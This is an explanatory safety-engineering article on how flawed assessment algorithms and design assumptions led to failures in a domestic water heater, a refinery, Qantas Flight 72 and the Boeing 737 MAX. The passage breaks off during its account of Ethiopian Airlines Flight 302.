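# How flawed assessment algorithms and design assumptions cause failures in high-stakes automated systems

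## How automated systems judge a situation, and where assumptions enter

An automated system measures something, forms a judgement from the measurements and acts on it. Autopilots, missile defences, emergency brakes in cars and the programs government offices use to work out who owes them money all work this way. The assessment algorithm is the part that turns sensor readings or records into a judgement, such as "stall", "hostile missile" or "debt owed". Its judgement can be wrong even when nothing has broken. Designers cannot check everything, so they take some things as true: that a sensor reads correctly, that other drivers will keep to their lanes, that a pilot will notice a warning light. Such a belief is a design assumption if safe operation depends on it.

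The work of a high-stakes automated system has five steps. The system collects readings (measurement), turns them into a statement about the world (assessment), selects a response (decision) and carries it out (action). The operator, who is supposed to supervise the system, then notices and corrects mistakes (human correction). The first four steps match the stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) used in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* to describe which parts of a task a machine has taken over. Human correction needs its own step because someone who used to do the job now watches a machine do it. As Parasuraman and colleagues also argued, automation changes what people do and does not merely replace them.

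### A water heater with a stuck thermostat

The electric immersion heater, which warms the hot-water cylinder in many British homes, goes through all five steps. Its thermostat senses the water temperature, compares it with a set point of about 60°C, and closes or opens an electrical contact. The element heats the water while the contact is closed. The occupant is the operator. If the thermostat sticks with the contact closed, the element keeps heating as if the water were cold.

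Older water heaters relied on the occupant to notice if the thermostat failed. When manufacturers changed the design in 2004, the trade magazine Building explained that the old design assumed the overheated system would eventually warm the cold-water tank too, and the occupant would notice. In theory, the system could overheat indefinitely without harm. But a woman in Penzance died in 2002 and a baby in Taunton in 2006, both after scalding water from the tank in the loft came through the ceiling while they slept.

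The old design assumed that its sensor, the thermostat, would open when the water was hot enough. Experience seemed to support this assumption. In *Coroner warns on lethal heater fault*, Woodward (2008) reported the Taunton coroner as saying that, apart from Penzance, no thermostat had failed in the previous fifty years (presumably meaning none with such a result).

The heater's safety also rested on an assumption about how objects behave, namely that the tank in the loft could hold near-boiling water. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) traced the scalding deaths mainly to plastic tanks whose bases stuck out over the edge of the boards beneath them. The HSE's *Scalding risk from domestic hot water systems* (2008) also advised householders to have the thermostat examined whenever a plastic tank replaced a metal one. That advice suggests how an assumption can become false after installation.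 When a plumber changes the tank, the old argument for the heater's safety no longer holds, even though nobody has touched the heater. Assumptions about people outside the system, such as other road users, are of the same kind.

Finally, the designers assumed that the operator, in this case the occupant, would notice the overheating and know what to do. In Taunton, the baby's mother did notice hot water coming out of the cold taps that evening, which was the family's first night together in the house. The HSE's list of warning signs includes hot water from cold taps, along with the instruction to switch the heater off, but it was published eighteen months later.

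The newer standard takes most of this burden off the occupant. It requires a cut-out that stops the current if the water reaches 98°C. According to Building, the cut-out must sense and act independently of the thermostat and keep the current off until someone resets it by hand. The standard did not protect people with existing heaters, which landlords had no duty to replace. The coroner thought the problem could affect 3.5 million homes.

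### How a small error grows

A stuck thermostat becomes dangerous when the controller repeatedly acts on the same false reading. Suppose a controller adds enough heat to warm the water by *d* degrees each time the reading is too low. With a working sensor, every action shows up in the next reading, so the temperature can overshoot the set point by *d* at most. With a sensor stuck on a low reading, the water has warmed by *n* × *d* degrees after *n* cycles, and the controller places no limit on *n*, so heating continues until something physical stops it. In The Independent's *Mother 'scalded as she slept'*, an HSE scientist describes how the Penzance cylinder passed 60°C, reached boiling point and filled the loft tank with boiling water.

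Meanwhile, the system's own actions reduce the operator's chance to correct it. Switching the heater off at 70°C solves the problem, but switching it off after the loft tank has filled with boiling water still leaves the tank overhead. The HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* sets a rule for industrial plants that an alarm should sound early enough for operators to complete their response before the situation escalates.

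Too many alarms can also overwhelm an operator. On 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted the process at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. For several hours, operators received more than one alarm every two or three seconds, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. They missed the liquid building up in one vessel, which overfilled, and an explosion followed. In the last eleven minutes before the explosion, two operators had 275 alarms to recognise, acknowledge and act on. Even if a designer had checked that a trained person had time to deal with each alarm separately, nobody could have supervised the system when so many arrived together.

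The HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists among the causes a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. Control room operators see the plant through the same instruments that the automation uses, so one false reading can cause both to err. Even when operators receive contrary evidence, they may still trust the automation, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

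### Broken parts, programming errors and functional insufficiencies

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes failures from errors in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the safety of airliner systems. A stuck thermostat is a failure because it no longer does what it was built to do. An error is a wrong action or omission by crew or mechanics, or a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, including programming. A digital thermostat whose program confuses Fahrenheit with Celsius has no broken part, and it will go wrong in the same way in every house.

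A functional insufficiency is a hazard that arises even though every component works as specified, because the specification does not fit the situation. For example, a thermostat may correctly read the water at the bottom of a cylinder while the water at the top is far hotter. The term comes from the car industry, where the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defined it in a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers both gaps in the specification, such as an unlisted, uncommon road sign, and technical limits, such as the range of a sensor. The insufficiency has no effect until some feature of the surroundings, called a triggering condition, activates it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

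These flaws are hard to separate cleanly from programming errors. The FAA counts mistakes in requirements as "errors", and ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults. They need different remedies, though. A second thermostat protects against a stuck one, and testing against the specification will expose the Fahrenheit mistake. But two working sensors with the same blind spot will give the same wrong reading, and a system can pass every test against a specification that omits a situation it later meets. For the same reason, safety engineers may miss hazards when they use fault trees, which combine the probabilities of failures and human errors. STPA is meant to find those hazards by searching for unsafe commands and the false beliefs behind them.

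In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, calls algorithms "brittle" when they cannot handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably. ISO considers this problem especially relevant to systems that use machine learning, where the rules come from examples rather than from a programmer.

ISO applies the idea to the operator as well. Suppose a car steers itself on the motorway while the driver watches, and a camera checks that the driver is watching. An accident happens only if the steering goes wrong, the driver is inattentive, and the camera misses the inattention. ISO classes the driver's lapse as "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which a manufacturer must plan for. On this view, "the driver will pay attention" is a design assumption that the manufacturer has to examine.

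### How much control the operator has

How much depends on the operator varies with the form of control, which Hawley places on a scale. Under manual control, people perform most or all of the task. Under in-the-loop control, the machine does part of the work, but people keep certain key functions and make most or all of the decisions. Under supervisory, or on-the-loop, control, the machine acts by itself while the operator watches and intervenes if needed. A fully autonomous system runs without human guidance, and nobody can intervene.

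In-the-loop and supervisory control differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. If a distracted or confused operator fails to respond, an in-the-loop machine waits for approval, while a supervised machine goes ahead, even though the equipment and the person may be identical.

Cars have their own automation scale, from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver monitors the road, a clear example of supervisory control. At Level 3, the car also monitors the road, and the driver only has to be ready to take over. From Level 4 up, the car has to handle problems by itself.

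Labels of this kind describe what designers intended, and a system may not fit its label. In the University of York's *Accidental autonomy* (2019), the computer scientist John McDermid pointed out that a system can be autonomous in effect, even if its makers never thought of it that way, if it makes decisions without involving the operator. He also wrote that a person needs knowledge and time to take over. The knowledge comes partly from training, and the time depends on the design. An operator who lacks either has only nominal supervisory control.

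### Severity classes and the credit for a competent crew

Aviation regulators have gone further than most in putting numbers on risk. Early in the design of an airliner, the manufacturer carries out a functional hazard assessment, which lists how each function could fail and gives each failure a severity class that determines how rare it must be. The binding rule, which the FAA revised in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), states this requirement in words such as "extremely improbable", and the accompanying guidance gives the numbers.

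| Severity class | Effect on the aircraft and the people aboard | Effect on the crew | Average frequency no higher than about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margins, possibly injuries | Significantly more work | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Too much work or distress to perform tasks reliably | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
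| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | 1 in a billion flight hours |

The FAA requires no calculation for minor failures. But it does require that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is calculated to be.

The one-in-a-billion target dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They then assumed, as a round guess, that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the risk equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA keeps the figure because safety in service has been acceptable, but it warns that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

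A failure's severity class depends on its outcome, which often depends on how the pilots respond. The FAA therefore lets manufacturers count the crew's ability to recognise a failure and limit its effects as an "alleviating factor". For example, a failure might destroy the aircraft if nobody responds but only add significantly to the workload if the pilots react correctly. Without counting on the pilots, the manufacturer must class this failure as catastrophic, with a limit of one in a billion. If it assumes they will react correctly, the failure is classed as major and may happen ten thousand times as often. The ban on single failures also no longer applies, and even a complex system without a backup can qualify.

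If a failure occurs once in 100,000 hours and the pilots respond wrongly with probability *q*, catastrophes occur at a rate of 10⁻⁵ × *q* per hour. Keeping that rate below 10⁻⁹ requires *q* to be below one in ten thousand. Manufacturers do not have to demonstrate this, because the FAA does not consider numerical estimates of crew error feasible at present. If the crew can recognise the warning and the response does not overload them, the analysis may assume that they respond correctly, which is equivalent to setting *q* to zero.

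The FAA attaches conditions to this credit. Crew action must not replace sound design. Manufacturers should consult pilots and human-factors specialists on whether crews will recognise the warning and can act in time, and should work out what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. In complex situations, they may need to confirm the specialists' opinion in a simulator or in flight. The value of such a test depends on what the pilots face in it. A crew that expects one failure and sees one warning has an easier task than a crew that meets several unexplained alarms at once, and the FAA notes that the number of simultaneous problems may affect how well a crew performs.

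## Qantas Flight 72: three sensors and a filter that let a false reading through

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when it twice pitched nose-down without any command from the pilots. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traced both events to the flight control computers, which had acted on a false value for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. The aircraft had three independent sources for the angle, and two were working normally.

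### Two pitch-downs in three minutes

The A330 carries three air data inertial reference units, which turn sensor signals into figures such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. At 12:40:26 local time, unit 1 began mixing brief false values, or spikes, into its output. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded repeatedly, and the captain's airspeed and altitude displays fluctuated, so he flew by the standby instruments and the first officer's display. None of the messages at that stage indicated a problem with the flight controls.

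At 12:42:27 the nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon. The captain immediately pulled back on the sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 150 feet in that time and a total of 690 feet before it began to climb. The force threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At 12:45:08 the aircraft pitched down again, to 3.5°, and lost 400 feet. The crew diverted to Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport.

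At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were sitting with their seat belts unfastened, and the ATSB found that injuries were much more common and more severe among people who were unbelted or standing.

### Three readings and a 1.2-second hold

The A330's computers automatically push the nose down when the angle of attack gets too high. Two functions do this by moving the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch. In the conditions of that flight, stall protection could move them by up to 4°, and a correction for a tendency to pitch up at high speed could add another 6°.

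For most measurements, the computers use the median of the three units' values, so one wild reading has no effect. Airbus could not do this for the angle of attack because of where the sensors sit. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways through the air, the two on the right can both be wrong by a similar amount and outvote the one that is correct. Airbus therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and kept sensor 3 for checking. In simplified form, the assessment algorithm worked like this:

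1. Twenty-five times a second, the computer compares each of the three values with their median.
2. If sensors 1 and 2 are both close to the median, the computer uses their average and limits how fast that figure can change.
3. If either of them deviates by more than a set amount, the computer ignores current readings and holds the last valid figure for 1.2 seconds. Further spikes during the hold have no effect.
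4. If a deviation lasts longer than one second, the computer rejects that unit's air data for the rest of the flight and relies on the other two.
5. When the hold ends, the computer takes the current average for one sample, without comparing the values or limiting the jump, and then goes back to normal operation.

By skipping the comparison in step 5, the design in effect assumed that a sensor still in use after 1.2 seconds must be giving correct readings again. If a sensor is stuck on a false value, the computer rejects it in step 4 after one second, before the hold ends. If the sensor produces one brief spike, the spike is over by the end of the hold. But a sensor that goes wrong, recovers and goes wrong again can still be in use and giving a false reading when the hold ends.

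Airbus reconstructed the first pitch-down by feeding spikes into an engineering simulation and comparing the resulting elevator movement with the flight recorder data. The following sequence matched that data.

| Time after first spike begins | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Figure the computer uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (average) |
| 0 seconds | False spike | 2.3° | 2.3° (hold begins) |
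| Within 1 second | Back to 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held; too short for rejection) |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° (second spike) | 2.3° | About 26° (hold ends; average accepted unchecked) |
| 1.2 to about 1.6 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26° |
| After about 1.6 seconds | Back to 2.3° | 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° |

Averaging halved the error, but the resulting 26° was still high enough to trigger both functions, which together moved the elevators by 10°. A figure above 30° would have caused a smaller movement, of only 6°, because the computers would have switched to a simpler mode without stall protection. The limit on how fast the figure could change, meant to smooth out sudden errors, then slowed its return to the true value. Both functions stayed active for about 1.8 seconds, during which the captain's sidestick could not override them.

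The computers were redundant too. The A330 has three primary flight control computers, each with two channels that make the same calculations and compare results. Separate teams wrote the software for the two channels, which reduces the chance of the same coding mistake in both. But both teams worked from the same specification, which contained the flaw. During the first pitch-down, the channels in computer 1 produced different results because they sampled the sensors at slightly different moments, and the system transferred control to other computers, as designed. Computer 2, which ran the same algorithm, was in charge when the second pitch-down began.

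The handovers had some benefit. After the second pitch-down, no remaining computer could run the system's normal mode, so the system fell back to the mode without stall protection. The ATSB concluded that this left little scope for further pitch-downs as large as the first.

### An altitude sent as an angle

Each data unit sends a measurement as a 32-bit string that includes a label and a value. The ATSB concluded that unit 1 had probably been attaching one measurement's value to another's label. The clearest evidence came from the Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound. In 88% of its spikes, the bits exactly matched those for the aircraft's altitude at that moment.

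The same explanation fits the angle-of-attack spikes. The bit that stands for 32,768 feet in an altitude message stands for 45° in an angle-of-attack message, and the bit for 4,096 feet stands for 5.625°. An altitude of 37,000 feet switches on both. The bits for the remaining 136 feet represent angles too small for the flight recorder to store. An altitude of 37,000 feet read as an angle would therefore be recorded as 45 + 5.625 = 50.625°, the value of the spikes recorded around both pitch-downs. The match is weaker than for the Mach number because one 50.625° spike came after the aircraft had started its descent.

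The unit tested itself continuously, and its manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, had estimated that these tests would detect 93.5% of failures. The mislabelling occurred between the stages they covered. The unit checked that values were within a plausible range before it packaged them with their labels. After packaging them, it added a parity bit, which lets the receiving computer detect a garbled message. Because the unit added this bit after the mislabelling, the message appeared intact when it arrived. Another test sent a message out and read it back, but used a dummy value instead of real flight data. Even a range check at the very end would have let the 50.6° spike through, because the permitted range for the angle of attack went up to 90°.

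### Why the reviews of 1991 and 1992 missed the flaw

Airbus added the 1.2-second hold after a December 1991 test flight of the A340, which shares the A330's flight control design. The original algorithm, taken from the smaller A320, had no hold. During the flight, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong together, and the computers rejected sensor 1, which was right. Airbus engineers considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring, so in their new design the computers had to use a fresh sample, without checking it, before another hold could begin.

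The change went through peer review, safety assessment, simulation and testing. The safety assessment described the effect seen on Flight 72, a pitch-down that "cannot be counteracted by the crew", and classed it as hazardous. Unlike Boeing's later assessment of the 737 MAX, it did not count on the pilots' response to reduce the danger.

The analysts missed a way the effect could occur. They identified one scenario, in which two data units sent wrong angles at the same time, and calculated its probability at less than one in a billion per flight hour. They also considered spikes from a single unit, but concluded that the algorithm could handle them. Airbus told the ATSB that it knew about spikes at the time, but had never seen more than a few on any one flight. Northrop Grumman's analysis of how its unit could fail did not include frequent spikes either.

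Testing could have exposed the flaw only if someone had tried two spikes with the right spacing, and Airbus said it was not practical to test every combination of inputs. The European Aviation Safety Agency said a regulator would not generally look closely at a design change of this kind, made before certification, unless it arose from a known or high-profile problem.

The ATSB did not present this as a failing unique to Airbus. Engineers had little guidance on how to search for such scenarios and relied heavily on expert judgement. The manuals and checklists that investigators sampled did not mention repeated spikes.

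### One event in 28 million flight hours

Flight 72 was the only known case of this flaw causing a pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. The observed rate is therefore:

1 ÷ 28,000,000 ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour

That is about 3.6 in 100 million, within the limit of one in 10 million for a hazardous effect. An aircraft type exactly at the limit would have had almost three such events over the same period. The observed rate is about 36 times Airbus's own stricter target of one in a billion. But this estimate is based on a single event, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about one in a billion to two in 10 million, so the true rate could be above or below the regulatory limit.

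The result also depends on the severity class. If the effect had been classed as catastrophic, the limit would have been one in a billion and the design would not have met it. The ATSB had good reasons to keep the classification at hazardous. The high-speed correction does not operate at approach speeds. Below 500 feet, stall protection activates only after two seconds of high readings, and by then the computer would have rejected the faulty unit. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the pilots did nothing.

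So a design can meet its target and still contain a flaw that injures more than a hundred people on one flight. The target limits how often an effect occurs, and this effect was rare mainly because the data unit rarely failed in this way, with three known cases in 128 million hours of unit operation. The filter stopped almost all the spikes on Flight 72, but the pair that got through would have had the same result on any A330 cruising in the same conditions.

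The risk was also spread unevenly across the fleet, and passengers on the Flight 72 aircraft faced a much higher risk than the average suggests. Two of the three failures involved the same unit, out of about 8,000 built. That unit had set off false stall warnings for half an hour on the same aircraft in September 2006, without any reported effect on the flight path, and then worked for two years without any reported problem. Nobody could have worked out the figure of 3.6 in 100 million before the aircraft entered service. The 1992 calculation covered the scenario that analysts had thought of, but not this one.

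### The redesign and the unexplained trigger

Eight days after the accident, Airbus instructed crews to switch off a data unit that showed the same fault. On 27 December 2008, a different unit failed in the same way on another Qantas A330. It sent out spikes for 24 seconds before the crew followed the procedure and switched off its air data function. The aircraft did not pitch down.

The permanent fix removed the 1.2-second hold. According to the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, the new software still averages sensors 1 and 2, but adds checks on whether all three agree. It also monitors each sensor for erratic behaviour over time and, if it finds a problem, rejects the associated air data for the rest of the flight. Qantas had the new software on all its A330s by November 2009. Airbus also reviewed how its computers processed the other measurements from the data units and changed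 several of those algorithms. It added the lessons about faulty data patterns to its guidance for designers (ATSB, 2011).

Nobody has established what made the unit start mislabelling its data. Investigators tested it with heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference. The ATSB's interim report, *In-flight upset* (2009), also describes a flight of about two hours in the aircraft near a naval radio transmitter at Learmonth. Neither the tests nor the flight revealed anything relevant. A programming error was very unlikely, since it should have affected many other units with the same software.

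The ATSB could not determine whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had triggered the fault by striking a chip. An expert advised testing the affected units with a broad spectrum of neutrons, but Airbus and Northrop Grumman did not think this worthwhile, partly because newer units already had memory that could correct such errors. The ATSB's best explanation was that a rare trigger had acted on a slight hardware weakness that few units shared.

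Radiation is the main reason to compare Flight 72 with the Airbus A320 recall of late 2025, but the two cases are only partly alike. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down. The autopilot stayed engaged, and 15 injuries were reported, according to Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025). Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and ordered urgent software or hardware changes for about 6,000 aircraft. The Belgian solar research centre SIDC, in *Single Event Upset*, considered the most likely trigger to be a particle strike that flipped a bit. In both cases, corrupted data made an aircraft pitch down. But the 2025 fault was traced to the elevator aileron computer, which is part of the flight control system itself,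 while on Flight 72 the flight control computers worked as specified and accepted a false reading from another unit. The A330's 1.2-second hold, which the A320 never had, played no part in the JetBlue incident.

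## The Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor and an expected pilot response

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere in Ethiopia, killing all 157 aboard. On both flights, one sensor gave a false angle of attack, and a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down in response. The A330 in the previous section had three sources for the angle, and the flaw was in how its computers filtered them. On the MAX, Boeing let MCAS act on one sensor at a time and relied on the pilots to correct any mistake.

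### What MCAS was for and how it worked

The MAX is a version of a 1967 airliner with new engines. The older 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines higher and further forward. At high angles of attack, the engines add to the aircraft's tendency to pitch up, and the control column then feels lighter than US regulations allow. This happens near a stall and in tight turns, which airliners seldom fly. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it chose software called MCAS. When the FAA (2020) cleared the aircraft to fly again, it explained that the MAX would not meet the regulations without MCAS.

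MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally adjust, or trim, the stabiliser so that the aircraft holds its attitude without a steady push or pull on the control column, which moves the elevators. If the stabiliser is far out of position, the pilot has to pull hard on the column to compensate, and even then the elevators may not be powerful enough.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, described the original logic in a report to the FAA. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), it worked as follows:

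1. MCAS can act when the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted.
2. If the measured angle of attack exceeds a threshold, which depends on the Mach number, MCAS moves the stabiliser to lower the nose.
3. When the angle falls below the threshold, MCAS moves the stabiliser back.
4. The pilots can stop or reverse the movement at any time with electric trim switches on their control wheels.
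5. If they use those switches and the angle still reads high, MCAS lowers the nose again five seconds later.

Step 5 makes sense if the sensor is right, because the pilot has just removed a correction the aircraft still needs. But if the sensor is stuck on a high value, each correction by the pilot resets MCAS and leads to another activation. MCAS also moved the stabiliser by a set increment regardless of its current position. If it moves the stabiliser by *m* degrees each time and the pilot takes back *p* degrees, the stabiliser is *n* × (*m* − *p*) degrees out of position after *n* cycles. As with the stuck thermostat, the error grows with every cycle unless the operator fully corrects it each time.

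### How MCAS gained authority

In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. It acted only at high speed, and only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, so a false angle-of-attack reading alone would not have triggered it in ordinary flight.

In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds because test pilots had found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall. Control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so they have to move further. The maximum movement rose to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In the version that entered service, a high angle reading was enough to trigger MCAS in manual flight with the flaps up.

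The NTSB reported that Boeing reassessed the hazard by having its pilots evaluate the new version in a motion simulator, and left the severity class unchanged. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel that the FAA set up with nine foreign regulators, found that Boeing did not update some of its certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed version. Boeing replied that it had told the FAA about the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff had observed the new version in flight tests. Both accounts may be true, since the JATR also found that information about MCAS had reached separate groups within the FAA in fragments.

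Michael Teal, Boeing's chief engineer for the 737 MAX programme, approved the redesign of MCAS. He later told the House committee that he had not known at the time that MCAS used a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

Some Boeing engineers raised both problems. In June 2016, a test pilot found MCAS undoing his trim during a low-speed manoeuvre. An engineer then asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately", which was false. Another wrote that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not think this was a safety issue. Participants in a review meeting on 22 June decided against a redesign, partly because they considered the effect of MCAS small. Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had judged repeated activation no worse than a single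 one. That judgement holds only if the pilot cancels each MCAS movement almost completely before the next.

### Three assumptions behind the "major" class

The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer who also did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether this left MCAS vulnerable to a single sensor failure. The sensors are exposed to birds and ground equipment, and CNN found at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. Without the number of hours flown, these reports don't give a failure rate, but they show that engineers had to expect such failures in service. Because the FAA bans catastrophic single failures, the design was acceptable only if the pilots could keep a false reading from causing a crash.

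Boeing expected pilots to recognise an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabiliser, in which the trim motor runs without a command. Pilots learn to respond by holding the column firmly, disengaging the autopilot and automatic throttle, cutting off the trim motor with two switches and trimming by hand. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots would readily notice the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the extra force needed on the column.

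A runaway motor can drive the stabiliser all the way to its limit, whereas MCAS stops after several seconds and starts again later. Indonesia's investigators said that pilots unaware of MCAS might mistake it for the 737's speed trim system, which also moves the stabiliser automatically in normal flight.

Most MAX pilots did not know about MCAS. On 30 March 2016, hours after programme leaders approved a more powerful version of it, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot did. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous model to switch to the MAX without simulator training. Minutes of a 2013 meeting record a warning of "greater certification and training impact" if staff emphasised that MCAS was new. Dennis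 Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, defended the omission, saying that manuals should give pilots what they need to fly the aircraft, without all the details of its systems.

**Pilots would respond within about three seconds.** The JATR gives three seconds as the reaction time in FAA guidance, while the House committee says Boeing expected a response within four. The extra second is presumably the time a pilot needs to recognise the fault. The JATR panel found no studies to support the guidance and noted that pilots in real accidents may take significantly longer. FAA guidance also let manufacturers assume that pilots would take "immediate action" to relieve heavy control forces, so designers did not need to consider what would happen if those forces lasted.

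If all three assumptions hold, an unwanted activation means a few seconds of extra work. Boeing therefore rated it "major" in the normal range of flight, which allows it to happen about once in 100,000 flight hours. The House committee noted that this rating did not require redundancy such as a second sensor.

Classifying an MCAS activation as major also limited the analysis. In a safety assessment, engineers look for every combination of failures that could have hazardous or catastrophic effects. For a major hazard, Boeing only had to show that the supporting systems met the standard for that class. It did not have to trace the activation back to a false angle-of-attack reading, or to identify everything else the same reading would trigger in the cockpit. A fault tree would have made the dependence on one sensor and on the crew explicit, as a later section shows.

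### A response that took more than ten seconds

Boeing had evidence against the third assumption from the start of the programme. On 1 November 2012, an engineer emailed colleagues about simulator tests in which the stabiliser ran away during a wind-up turn, a tight turn at a high angle of attack. One pilot, working well with a colleague, recognised the problem and responded in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to reach the cut-off switches and found the result "catastrophic", because he could not stop the aircraft from exceeding its speed limit.

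The engineer asked whether training would make pilots quick enough to justify the hazardous class, or whether Boeing should assume that some would be slow and "step up to catastrophic". Boeing chose hazardous for this manoeuvre. It repeated the ten-second result in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots about it.

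The test showed that a few seconds of delay could change the outcome from manageable to fatal, and that even a professional test pilot could be too slow. It does not show how long an average airline pilot would take, because it involved very few pilots and a more demanding manoeuvre than the climbs in which the accidents began. It also came before Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and the test pilots did not have to deal with the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off.

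### Lion Air 610 and the flight before it

Shortly before the Lion Air crash, mechanics fitted a replacement sensor on the left side of the aircraft. A repair shop had miscalibrated it, so it read about 20° too high. Investigators could not determine whether the mechanics had tested it properly after installation.

On the first flight with this sensor, the day before the crash, the left control column began to shake as the nose lifted for take-off. The shaking, a stall warning produced by a device called a "stick shaker", continued for the rest of the flight. The left-hand airspeed and altitude readings were lower than those on the right, which set off the alerts IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds.

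The crew countered several activations before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped them. The captain cut off the trim motor, switched it back on, and cut it off again when the problem returned almost immediately. The pilots then trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

The captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light. But the written defect entry was incomplete and nobody fixed the fault, according to a summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT. An alert called AOA DISAGREE should have shown that the two sensors' readings differed, but it did not work on more than 80% of the MAX fleet because the software made it depend on an optional display. Boeing had known this since 2017 and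 planned to fix it in 2020.

The next morning, a different crew took off from Jakarta with the same faulty sensor. The stick shaker activated again, and the same speed and altitude alerts appeared. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later for its speed. The NTSB used the flight recorder data to describe what followed:

- After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up.
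- Five seconds after they finished, MCAS activated again, and they countered it again.
- The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting.
- They retracted the flaps, and MCAS activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The crew countered each activation, but the last few only partly.

At that rate, the crew faced an activation about every 18 seconds, on top of the continuing alarms. The aircraft hit the sea at about 06:31 local time. Investigators later found in a simulator that after two activations without correction, the column became too heavy to move.

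The KNKT listed nine contributing factors, and Euronews (2019) summed up its findings as a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), the KNKT concluded that Boeing was the catalyst, but that the crash would not have happened without the other factors.

### Ethiopian 302: a crew that could have known about MCAS

After the first crash, regulators and Boeing again relied on pilots. In an emergency directive on 7 November 2018, the FAA told crews how to recognise the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructed them to cut off the trim motor and leave it off for the rest of the flight. The directive did not mention MCAS, but Boeing described the function in a message to airlines three days later. Ethiopian Airlines passed this information to its pilots electronically.

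Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa at 08:38 local time on 10 March 2019. Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5°, about 59° above the right one. The stick shaker and a general warning called Master Caution activated. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, calculated that the airspeed alert appeared five seconds after the stick shaker and the altitude alert two seconds after that. The pilots never mentioned either alert, and the BEA thinks they probably did not see them.

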